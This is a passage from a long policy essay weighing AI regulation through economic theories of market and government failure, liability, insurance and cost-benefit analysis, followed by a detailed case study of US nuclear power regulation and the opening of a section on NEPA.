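2. Do existing protections, such as courts and the companies' own care, fall short?
3. Would a named measure reduce the harm?
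4. Can people trust the responsible body to carry the measure out?
5. Do the gains exceed the costs, and would a lighter measure do as well?

Economists and lawyers arrived at these questions through older arguments over innovation, pollution and accidents.

### Real markets and real governments

In 1969 the American economist Harold Demsetz complained that economists kept comparing real markets with imaginary governments. He criticized Kenneth Arrow, who had shown why a free market might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Arrow then assumed that government would bring the economy closer to the best result. Demsetz agreed that an ideal government might do so, but objected that Arrow had given no reason to think an actual one would.

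Demsetz called this habit the "nirvana approach". Someone who follows it sees that the world falls short of an ideal and concludes that the world is inefficient. In a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he proposed instead comparing only arrangements that could really exist and choosing the one that seems likely to come closest to the ideal.

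He named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages and that are easy to commit when thinking about AI. People commit the "grass greener" fallacy when they see that a company tests its models badly and hand the testing to an agency without asking whether the agency has any testers. They commit the "free lunch" fallacy when they treat every remaining risk as waste, as though it could be removed without giving anything up. They commit the "people could be different" fallacy when they propose a plan that would work only if executives were candid and officials were patient.

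People who favour markets can make the same mistakes. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) argues that Demsetz himself did. Two years before he attacked the nirvana approach, Demsetz published a theory of why societies adopt private property. Cole thinks it "exemplifies perfectly" the error, because it analysed a single institution while claiming to compare several. Anyone who argues only that governments fail and should therefore leave AI companies alone repeats this error.

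Demsetz's advice is hard to follow when one of the institutions doesn't exist yet. People can look at how OpenAI and Anthropic behave now, but they can only predict how a new agency would behave, and it is tempting to predict whatever suits their argument.

### How public remedies fail

Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to make such forecasts less of a guess. Economists already had a theory of why markets fail, and in *A Theory of “Non-Market Failure”*, Wolf (1978) set out to build a matching theory for governments. He started from the claim that a market's inadequacies are a necessary but not sufficient condition for public action, a point he traced to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Policy analysts later turned this into what *The Failure of Market Failure* describes as a "double market failure test", which requires the analyst to identify both what is wrong with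 the market and how officials are likely to go wrong when they try to fix it.

Wolf thought much of the trouble with government agencies came from their being funded by taxes rather than by customers. Because nobody buys what an agency produces, it is hard to tell whether it is any good. There is usually only one agency for each subject, with no profit-and-loss account and no reliable way to close a failed programme. Politicians also often get much more credit for publicising a problem and passing a law than for making the law work.

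Wolf derived four kinds of failure from these conditions. First, an agency that can't measure its real results develops internal goals, which he called "internalities", and its staff pursue those instead. For example, he quoted an order from the head of the US Navy telling commanders not to underspend in 1972, in case the next year's budget shrank. The American postal service paid postmasters according to how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had. Second, agencies let costs rise because no competitor undercuts them. Third, their blunt rules have side effects in areas nobody was monitoring, as when American limits on aircraft noise strained relations with Britain and France over Concorde. Fourth, public programmes create inequalities of power, because someone has to exercise the authority they confer.

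An AI safety agency would be especially vulnerable to the problem of internal goals. Its purpose would be to prevent catastrophes, and nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents. It could count the safety frameworks it had read or the models it had tested, and after a few years its staff might be working mainly to raise those numbers. Regulation could also have side effects. A developer might train its models to just below the legal threshold or move its training abroad.

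Wolf's remedy was to ask, before adopting a policy, who would have to do what, when, and against what resistance. He complained that policy studies almost never did this. To show how much it matters, he cited several dozen American weapons systems whose costs had tripled, on average, between the start of development and delivery.

He didn't conclude that governments should do less. He wrote that whether the public failure or the market failure is greater is "in general, indeterminate", and that it is much easier to tell a failure's direction than its size. He picked his examples to illustrate the theory, so they show only that such failures happen.

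### Where liability runs out

Any company that injures strangers may already have to pay damages under ordinary liability law, so an advocate of safety rules has to show that liability isn't enough.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that bear on the choice between making injurers pay afterwards and imposing safety rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

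A little algebra shows why ability to pay and escape from suit matter so much. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, that the probability of an accident is then p(x), and that an accident would do harm h. The best level of precaution for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A company that always had to pay for the whole harm would choose the same x out of self-interest. But suppose victims manage to sue successfully only with probability q, and the company owns only a, which is less than h. The company then does best for itself by minimising

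x + p(x) × q × a

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion in harm, the company responsible has $20 billion in assets, and a lawsuit against it has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the accident happened, the company would lose $10 billion on average, a tenth of the harm. A precaution that costs $50 million and lowers the probability of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save the public $100 million on average. It would save the company only $10 million, so a company that cared only about its legal exposure would skip it.

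Courts can correct part of this. If injurers escape liability half the time, courts can restore the incentive to be careful by doubling the damages for those who are caught. But raising damages from $100 billion to $200 billion adds no incentive for a company that can't pay the first amount, so the correction fails in the largest cases.

Knowledge of the risk is the consideration least favourable to regulating frontier developers, since they know more about their models than a regulator does. If a company knows best which precautions are worth their cost, it makes sense to let it choose them and pay for its mistakes. The company's advantage is smaller for novel dangers, though. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that even a model's makers may be unaware of some of its capabilities at first. They also think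 some government bodies know much more than almost any company about stopping foreign spies, who might try to steal a model. A disclosure rule can also narrow the gap in knowledge, so a regulator's ignorance is an argument for requiring disclosure as well as against detailed technical orders.

Whether an AI company could pay for a disaster depends on how large the disaster is. Google could pay for $1 billion of property damage, the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but no company could pay for a pandemic.

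AI companies have a high chance of escaping suit when their models are misused. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack has good reason to hide which model it was. Even if the police find out, a victim usually has to show that a particular defendant more probably than not caused the harm. If three companies' models could equally well have helped, the probability for each is about a third, and none of the companies pays. Courts have sometimes divided damages according to each firm's likely share of the blame, which restores the incentive if they can estimate the shares. An agent that breaks out of its developer's own systems may leave a clearer trail in the logs, although the developer keeps them.

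Liability costs less to run than regulation when there are many firms and few accidents, because courts act only after someone has been hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But there are very few frontier developers. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring them to report safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. Licensing each release would impose a far greater burden, much of it from delay.

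Shavell concluded that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment usually call for direct regulation. By his criteria, the worst AI harms seem to call for it too, mainly because no developer could pay for them. But his companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators, who lack full information, can enforce a minimum standard, and the threat of being sued gives companies a reason to exceed it.

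In Shavell's model, regulation falls short because the regulator doesn't know enough. A regulator may also be lazy, captured or under orders from a president, and anyone using the model has to consider those problems separately.

### Insurance

The law could require companies to insure against disasters they couldn't pay for. An insurer could then do much of a regulator's work by charging careless companies more, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore its advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this happens and applies the answer to frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which he says did not fund the research.

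The main obstacle is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and prices more than offset this. Trout found that insurers have enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws, but also that they have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

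Trout concluded that insurance can do the most good for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Markets do little to discipline companies over these accidents, and executives are especially likely to misjudge them. He thinks frontier AI fits this description because companies are racing for market share and their founders are overconfident. He doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear by itself, so he recommends a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone. He thinks a looser requirement covering routine risks would work less well.

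Trout's article suggests that the state could require AI developers to buy insurance and leave some of the inspecting to insurers. That requirement would itself expand regulation, so the article doesn't show that insurance makes regulation unnecessary. Trout doesn't compare this approach in detail with licensing or direct supervision, so he can't say which would work better. His mutual would have mixed incentives, because its members would share the cost of one another's disasters but would also be inspecting themselves. Every policy also has a limit, and the insurer loses nothing more once losses pass it.

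### Disorder and abuse

A regulator that is strong enough to stop a dangerous company is also strong enough to bully a harmless one. Simeon Djankov, Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2003), in *The New Comparative Economics*, made this the centre of a theory of institutions. They arranged ways of controlling business by the amount of power each gives the state. Market discipline comes at one end, followed by private lawsuits, then regulation, and finally state ownership. As the state gains power, people lose less to what they called disorder, the harm that private parties do to one another. They lose more to what they called dictatorship, the harm done by the state and its officials. The best arrangement is the one that minimises the sum:

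total loss = loss from private disorder + loss from state abuse

On this reasoning, a country should give the state more power over AI companies only as long as each new power prevents more private harm than it causes through abuse. A reporting rule gives officials little power to abuse. A power to block releases lets them stop a dangerous model, but also lets them punish a company whose chatbot embarrasses a minister. The risk of such abuse is smaller where judges are independent and the press is free, so the same law could be right for one country and wrong for another. The trade-off holds only if the state uses its power about as well as it can. A badly written law might increase abuse without preventing any harm.

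The theory also helps separate the worry that a regulator will be incompetent from the worry that it will be abusive, which people often confuse. More money and staff can help an incompetent agency but make an abusive one more dangerous. Hiring more engineers won't reassure someone who fears that a president will use AI rules against his critics. Giving the agency narrow powers, with published reasons for its decisions and quick appeals to a court, would help.

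### The American government's own test

Federal agencies in the United States have to answer similar questions before they issue an important rule. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires an agency to identify the problem, including any failure of private markets or public institutions that makes action necessary, and to assess how serious it is. The agency must check whether existing rules helped cause the problem. It must also weigh the alternatives, including not regulating, and may go ahead only if it concludes that the benefits justify the costs. A White House office reviews the result.

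Circular A-4, issued by the White House budget office, explains how to do the sums. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring the 2003 version back. The choice matters for harms that may be decades away, because the two versions use different discount rates, the yearly percentages by which an agency marks down future costs and benefits. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7%, with a lower rate as an optional extra where a rule affects later generations. The 2023 version used 2%. The value today of preventing damage D in thirty years' time is

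D / (1 + r)³⁰

where r is the discount rate. If D is $1 trillion, prevention is worth about $550 billion at 2%, $410 billion at 3% and only $130 billion at 7%. An AI rule costing $300 billion would pass at the two lower rates and fail at the highest, although the danger and the remedy would be the same.

The order is a limited safeguard. It binds federal agencies but not Congress or the states, so lawmakers in California and New York could write their AI laws without following it. A company can't sue an agency just for violating it. The order also focuses much more on a rule's costs and benefits than on whether the agency is fit to hold the power.

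An agency often can't estimate a rule's benefit, for example how much it would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. In such cases Circular A-4 recommends a break-even calculation of how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost.

### A one-year pause, in numbers

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the AI forecasting organisation Epoch AI, offers a break-even figure of this kind for a one-year pause in AI development. Roughly 60 million people, or about 0.7% of the world's population, die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented those deaths, delaying it by a year would let 0.7% of everyone alive die. A pause would therefore have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worth it.

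The calculation makes the strong assumption that advanced AI would end death from disease and old age almost as soon as it arrived. If AI would prevent only a tenth of a year's deaths, the bar falls to 0.07 points. Barnett's figure also counts only people alive now. Giving weight to future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, would make the bar far lower, while adding AI's other benefits, such as higher incomes, would raise it.

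Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause could have one of three outcomes. It might cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, perhaps because researchers use the year to find flaws in their safety methods. It might raise the risk by 2 points, perhaps because a less careful developer outside the pause takes the lead. Or it might make no difference.

| | Gloomier estimate | Rosier estimate |
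|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pause succeeds | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that it backfires | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it makes no difference | 40% | 30% |
| Expected cut in risk, in points | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Clears Barnett's 0.7-point bar? | No | Yes |

The expected cut in risk is 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on the more pessimistic estimate and 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.0 points on the more optimistic one. If success lowers the risk by 2 points and backfiring raises it by 2, a pause exceeds the 0.7-point threshold only if its chance of success is more than 35 percentage points higher than its chance of backfiring.

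The calculation uses the amount by which a pause would reduce the risk from AI, not the total risk. Two people who put the total risk at 10% and 60% could still agree about the pause if they agreed on how many percentage points it would cut. The total only limits how large that cut can be, since a pause can't reduce a 1% risk by 2 points.

A different estimate of the harm from delay can also reverse the conclusion. If advanced AI would prevent only half of a year's deaths, the threshold falls to 0.35 points, and even the more pessimistic pause scenario meets it. But a pause that is more likely to backfire than to succeed is not justified at any threshold, even if people count every future generation and assume the delay itself does no harm.

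The comparison should also include lighter measures. Suppose a reporting rule would cut the risk by only 0.1 points but delay nothing. The rule is clearly better on the more pessimistic estimate, because the pause falls 0.3 points short of the reduction needed to justify it. If the two measures can't be combined, the pause is better on the more optimistic estimate, where it exceeds the needed reduction by 0.3 points.

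### When proof may come too late

These calculations need estimates, and the evidence for them may arrive only with the disaster, which strengthens the precautionary reply. A government that wrongly delays a model can allow its release a year later, but nobody can recall a model that anyone can download, or undo the deaths it helped cause. It makes sense to accept more temporary mistakes to avoid permanent ones. Requiring proof before acting would leave the risk unreduced until the proof arrived.

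The strictest version of the precautionary principle requires the state to forbid anything that might endanger the public until its maker proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this as bad policy because it ignores the harm that the prohibition might do. They are more favourable to the European Union's version, which weighs the harm from acting against the harm from not acting. Some scholars make a stronger argument, that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock call this sound in theory but doubt that it tells governments what to do about AI, because research will continue in authoritarian states if democracies hold back, and advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The argument therefore favours neither regulation nor restraint, since either could lead to an infinite loss.

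Opponents of regulation often argue that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for most inventions, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had killed everyone. Their stronger objection is that laws are hard to reverse and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day.

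Winter and Bullock therefore propose that governments build the ability to regulate before committing to rules. Governments would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for model evaluations and hire experts, so they could act quickly and competently if a serious danger appeared. They could also pass conditional rules that take effect only after a specified event. In this view, preparation can't wait for certainty, because recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times what its American counterpart receives, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

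The proposal suits people who disagree about the size of the risk, because reports and expertise are useful whether the risk turns out to be large or small. It also answers part of the precautionary worry without giving officials a veto. But Winter and Bullock overstate the case when they recommend almost unlimited spending. They argue that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over. It wouldn't if the impact were small, and they don't estimate its size. Wolf would also ask what a large staff of regulators would do for years without much to regulate.

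They take seriously the objection that officials with new powers will look for ways to use them. Their main answer is oversight by elected politicians. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use these against its opponents. A skilled team of model testers is harder to misuse than a power to seize a company, so much of what they propose poses little of the danger that Djankov and his colleagues described. It may also do little good by itself, because somebody still needs the authority to stop a release if the testers find something terrible.

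### The burden of proof

People use "burden of proof" in two senses in this debate. Under a licensing law, a company has to prove that its model is safe. But before such a law exists, its supporters have the burden of persuading legislators to pass it. They can't meet that burden by saying that companies should have to prove safety, because that is the conclusion they need to give reasons for.

It seems fair to ask advocates for stronger evidence when they request more power, because a more powerful measure would do more damage if they turned out to be wrong and would be harder to undo. A rule that makes five companies report serious incidents needs only a plausible danger and a body able to read the reports. Compulsory audits need some evidence that auditors can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. For a power to block releases, advocates should also show that officials would use it on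 the right models and that companies could appeal to somebody independent. Public ownership needs the most evidence, since it removes the separation between the regulator and the company.

Someone who believes catastrophe is imminent could object that such a scale favours mild measures, which may be useless against the worst dangers. The objection has some force. If a reporting rule would do nothing to stop an engineered pandemic, its lighter burden is no reason to choose it over a measure that would. But although a larger danger justifies accepting weaker evidence that a strong measure would work, some evidence is still needed.

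The scale also has to apply to those who want less regulation, since they can ask for drastic and lasting measures too. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because it would have been hard to undo. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if the ban had proved a mistake, the country might have had to live with it for most of the decade. Its supporters were asking lawmakers to block nearly all state AI laws before anyone knew which ones would be harmful.

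## Nuclear power: strict civilian rules and an arms race

Tabarrok's main historical example was nuclear technology. Governments did regulate nuclear power stations strictly while racing to build nuclear weapons. But this supports his bolder claim, that government involvement makes the most dangerous uses worse, only if the civilian rules contributed to the arms race. Those rules could also have been a mistake simply because they cost more than the safety was worth.

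### One agency for bombs, power stations and safety

Nuclear power in the United States began as a government monopoly. In 1946 Congress put the wartime bomb programme under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which at first concentrated on weapons, according to a Department of Energy history. A 1954 law then allowed private companies to build reactors. It required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the *History* of today's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The officials who decided whether a reactor was safe enough therefore worked for an agency that wanted it built.

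Companies still hesitated, because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million of damage. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million from the government and capped total liability at $560 million. A government study that year estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap. Congress later required reactor owners to share the cost of an accident at any plant, up to a limit that is now roughly $16 billion, and in 2024 it extended the Act for another forty years. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, call such caps a hidden subsidy because the public pays for any damage above them. They cite an estimate that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost $166 billion.

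In Shavell's terms, the Act weakened the threat of being sued, so safety depended more on rules. Someone who thinks the government over-regulated reactors should say whether they would also make the owners fully liable.

The AEC's double role eventually discredited it. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a comfortable arrangement between the electricity companies, the AEC and a friendly congressional committee, which activists and ambitious politicians broke up in the 1970s. In hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, activists accused the AEC of hiding its own engineers' doubts. In October 1974, President Ford signed a law abolishing the AEC, and in January 1975 the NRC took over regulation while a separate agency took over research and development, according to a history by Wellock and Boyle (2025).

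Regulation had started to get tougher before the split, though, in about 1970 by Benson's account. In July 1971, a court ruled that the AEC must assess each plant's environmental effects itself. The AEC's reviews averaged 14 months for construction permits it issued before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed after it.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Researchers agree that costs rose steeply but disagree about how much of the rise to blame on regulation.

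The broadest study, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some periods and countries they fell. The study concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. If so, something about American institutions probably drove up costs there, and regulation is an obvious candidate.

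Two groups of critics replied. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that South Korea was the only country where costs had clearly fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility, without an independent audit. Both they and Gilbert and colleagues objected to leaving out interest. Gilbert and colleagues also presented their own data on 180 reactors, more than 97% of which had gone over budget. The average overrun was 117%, against 13% for power stations burning fuels such as coal and gas and 1% for solar farms.

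In a rejoinder, *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) said the critics had confused whether reactors cost more over the years with whether each one cost more than its builders predicted. They are right that these differ, because a country could build ever cheaper reactors and still underestimate the cost of every one. They also said that financing costs vary so much between countries and decades that they obscure any trend in construction costs.

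But interest matters a great deal to the argument about regulation, because delay is one of the main ways regulation costs money. Suppose a plant takes $5 billion of work, spread evenly over the years of construction, and the company borrows at 8%. If construction takes five years, the company owes about $5.9 billion on opening day. If the same work takes twelve years, it owes about $7.9 billion. The critics mostly wanted to show that nuclear power is a bad investment, but their point about interest is also a reason to think that overnight figures, which leave it out, understate the harm done by slow licensing.

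Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the original study, later used it to blame the regulators directly. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he points to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The NRC then paused licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, including for plants already under construction. The median cost of reactors finished after the accident was 2.8 times that of earlier ones, and they took 2.2 times as long to build.

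Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Companies started most of these reactors between 1967 and 1978, so those still unfinished in March 1979 were more likely to be ones already going badly. Costs were also climbing before the accident. According to the Cato Institute, they rose by 190% over the period among the 48 reactors started in those years and finished before the accident. Nordhaus attributes part of the earlier rise to the rules that followed the 1971 court ruling, but by his figures reactors finished after those rules cost only about 25% more than reactors finished before the ruling. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when utilities already faced unsteady demand and other economic trouble.

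### Inside the cost accounts

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so switching between designs doesn't explain the increase.

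They then split the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase, and reactor hardware for much less. Regulation could easily produce this pattern, since it can require people to redraw plans and check paperwork, but so could bad management. A survey of construction workers from the period found that they were unproductive for about three-quarters of their hours, and that more than a quarter of the wasted time was spent waiting for materials and tools.

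The most quoted figure from this paper, that safety regulation caused 30% of the cost increase, applies only to the containment building (the steel and concrete shell around the reactor) between 1976 and 2017. The Institute for Progress, for example, wrongly gives it as the minimum share for plants built between 1976 and 1988. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The 30% also includes only the effect of inspectors and other safety staff slowing work on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted redesigns separately, as research and development, although safety was one reason for them. The share for a whole plant could therefore be lower or much higher, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

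How the rules raised costs is clearer than how much they raised them. Regulators changed requirements during construction, so workers tore out finished pipes and engineers redesigned whatever was in the way of the new ones. The Institute for Progress reports that the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. In 2009, seven years after the maker of a new reactor design had applied for approval, the NRC required the design to withstand an aircraft strike. Some people blame that change for delays at the plants then using the design.

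China's experience also suggests that unstable rules were a large part of the problem. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs there halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while American costs have risen about tenfold since the 1960s. The paper credits stable regulation, along with domestically made components and cheap state loans, so it's hard to tell how much the stable rules contributed. Still, China adopted advanced safety features after Fukushima without a sharp rise in costs, so strict requirements may be affordable when builders know them in advance.

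### What the rules did for safety

Benson is one of the few to test whether closer scrutiny made American reactors safer. He compared reactors by how long the regulator had spent reviewing their operating licences, adjusting for age, technical features and economic conditions. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month. If that held over a wide range, a review twice as long would be associated with about a quarter fewer incidents.

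He says he hasn't shown cause and effect. The incidents were also minor, and fewer minor faults don't necessarily mean a smaller chance of a meltdown. But his result counts against the view that the delay was all waste, and so does an older study he describes. In it, Linda Cohen looked at objections that members of the public and others raised at licensing hearings in the 1970s. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Cohen concluded that licensing took so long mainly because the regulator's own staff weren't sure the reactors were safe.

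No accident at an American commercial reactor has demonstrably killed a member of the public through radiation. Nordhaus takes this as evidence that the rules of the 1980s were unnecessary, since Three Mile Island did no detectable harm to public health without them. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to regulation as a whole. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, and American regulators had insisted on such buildings from early on. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. Any number I gave would be a guess, but the order of events suggests that the early rules added a lot of safety at fairly low cost and that later ones added less at a much higher cost.

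The rules may also have caused deaths. When a utility abandoned a reactor, it often burned coal instead, and estimates of deaths per unit of electricity are usually hundreds of times higher for coal than for nuclear power, mostly because of air pollution. But the worst nuclear accidents are so rare that a few decades without one are weak evidence that reactors are safe. Gilbert and colleagues cite a projection that the world has a 50% chance of another accident at least as large as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

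### Whether civilian rules fed the arms race

The timing is evidence against the view that strict civilian rules drove governments towards weapons. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, a few years before civilian regulation became strict. The Soviet Union was much more relaxed about the safety of its power stations, so on this view it should have built fewer weapons, but its arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

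It's also hard to see how the rules could have had this effect. The plutonium and enriched uranium for American bombs came from government plants, such as the one at Hanford in Washington State, which needed no commercial licence. A utility that abandoned a reactor in Ohio didn't free up anything the weapons designers lacked. The civilian rules were in force during the arms race, but the government left its own most dangerous work outside them. That supports Tabarrok's narrower point that a state may restrain companies without restraining itself.

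Looser rules for the civilian industry could even have helped more countries get nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Safety rules don't address this risk, so governments dealt with it through separate rules against diverting civilian material into bombs.

The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested weapons keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine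 have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American military protection also made countries such as West Germany and Japan less likely to want a bomb, and making one is difficult and expensive.

Inspectors check a country's nuclear material against its accounts, which works well as long as the country declares all of it. They discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and many governments then agreed to let inspectors visit undeclared sites too. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea's plutonium figures were inconsistent, but the country still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also did little to slow the countries that already had weapons. The Soviet arsenal roughly tripled in the sixteen years after the treaty took effect.

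### The histories that didn't happen

Critics of nuclear regulation think that under lighter rules, American companies would have kept building reactors at 1960s prices, coal plants would have closed decades earlier, and accidents would have stayed about as rare. Defenders think that lighter rules would have led to a serious accident, after which voters might have shut the industry down, and that high interest rates and weak demand would have ended the boom in reactor building anyway. Neither view is absurd, but critics have to assume that the later rules prevented very little, and defenders have to assume that the plants of the early 1970s were considerably more dangerous than their record suggests.

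Tabarrok's argument about weapons depends on the odd assumption that nuclear bombs would have been less threatening if governments had left reactors alone. Cheap nuclear electricity would have been a real benefit, but it wouldn't have reduced the danger from nuclear missiles.

### The turn towards speed

American policy has recently moved toward the critics' position. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to license reactors efficiently as well as safely. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits.

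It isn't clear what being "efficient" requires of the NRC, or what happens if it fails. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) warns that so many legal changes at once are overwhelming the agency and could unsettle investors. This is a serious worry because shifting rules made reactors expensive in the 1970s, and this reform, though meant to make them cheaper, could do the same.

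The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends ending mandatory hearings and reviewing the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", which can require a company to reduce doses already within the legal limit. It also recommends giving the NRC enough staff. These proposals complement each other, because an agency with a deadline and too few engineers must either miss the deadline or check less.

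Nobody can yet say whether the reforms work. The last two reactors to open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost over $16 billion more than estimated and were seven years late, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* counted 94 American reactors in 2026 and none under construction. Faster licensing will do little if companies still can't build on budget or compete with cheap natural gas.

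### From reactors to AI models

The third of the five questions is whether a named measure would reduce the harm. For nuclear power, the answer depends heavily on the measure. Containment buildings very probably reduced the harm, many later requirements may have added little, and no power-station safety rule could have limited the arms race. Nuclear regulation is too broad a category to call a success or a failure as a whole, and AI regulation probably is too.

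The fourth question is whether people can trust the responsible body. The AEC's record is a reason not to ask one agency to both promote an industry and police it. Splitting the AEC removed that conflict but left the NRC with lopsided incentives, because the public would blame it for an accident, while hardly anyone would blame it for a reactor that nobody built. The recent reforms counter this by ordering the NRC to approve reactors quickly, but that could give it a conflict like the AEC's. A government that wants its companies to win an AI race would put an AI regulator under similar pressure.

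The differences between reactors and AI models support both sides of the debate over regulation. A new rule can ruin a reactor project if workers have already poured the concrete. AI developers can often change a model or add a safeguard without starting again, so changing AI rules should waste less finished work. But AI models are harder to track than reactors and uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh. Someone can copy a model file in secret, and once a developer has published it, no inspector can account for every copy.

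Governments built the bomb themselves, so they could restrict power companies without slowing their weapons laboratories. But rules that slow AI companies may also slow military work on AI, as Mathers argued against Tabarrok, unless the government exempts it.

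## US environmental law: review procedures and clean air rules

Critics of AI regulation, including Tabarrok, also cite the American environmental movement of the 1970s as a safety campaign whose laws ended up working against its aims. They usually mean the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. They blame it for delaying wind farms and power lines. But the same movement also won the Clean Air Act of 1970, which works very differently. *The National Environmental Policy Act* (2011) says that many people confuse NEPA with laws that regulate pollution. Any lesson for AI has to take both kinds of law into account.

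### How an environmental review works

NEPA requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a railway or a pipeline across public land. If an agency doesn't expect significant effects, it can write a shorter environmental assessment instead. For types of project that it has already judged harmless, it can use a "categorical exclusion" and usually skip both.

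The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not require an agency to choose the cleanest option. An agency may conclude that a mine will ruin a valley, publish that conclusion and still approve the mine. In a 1989 ruling quoted in *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), the Supreme Court said that NEPA forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

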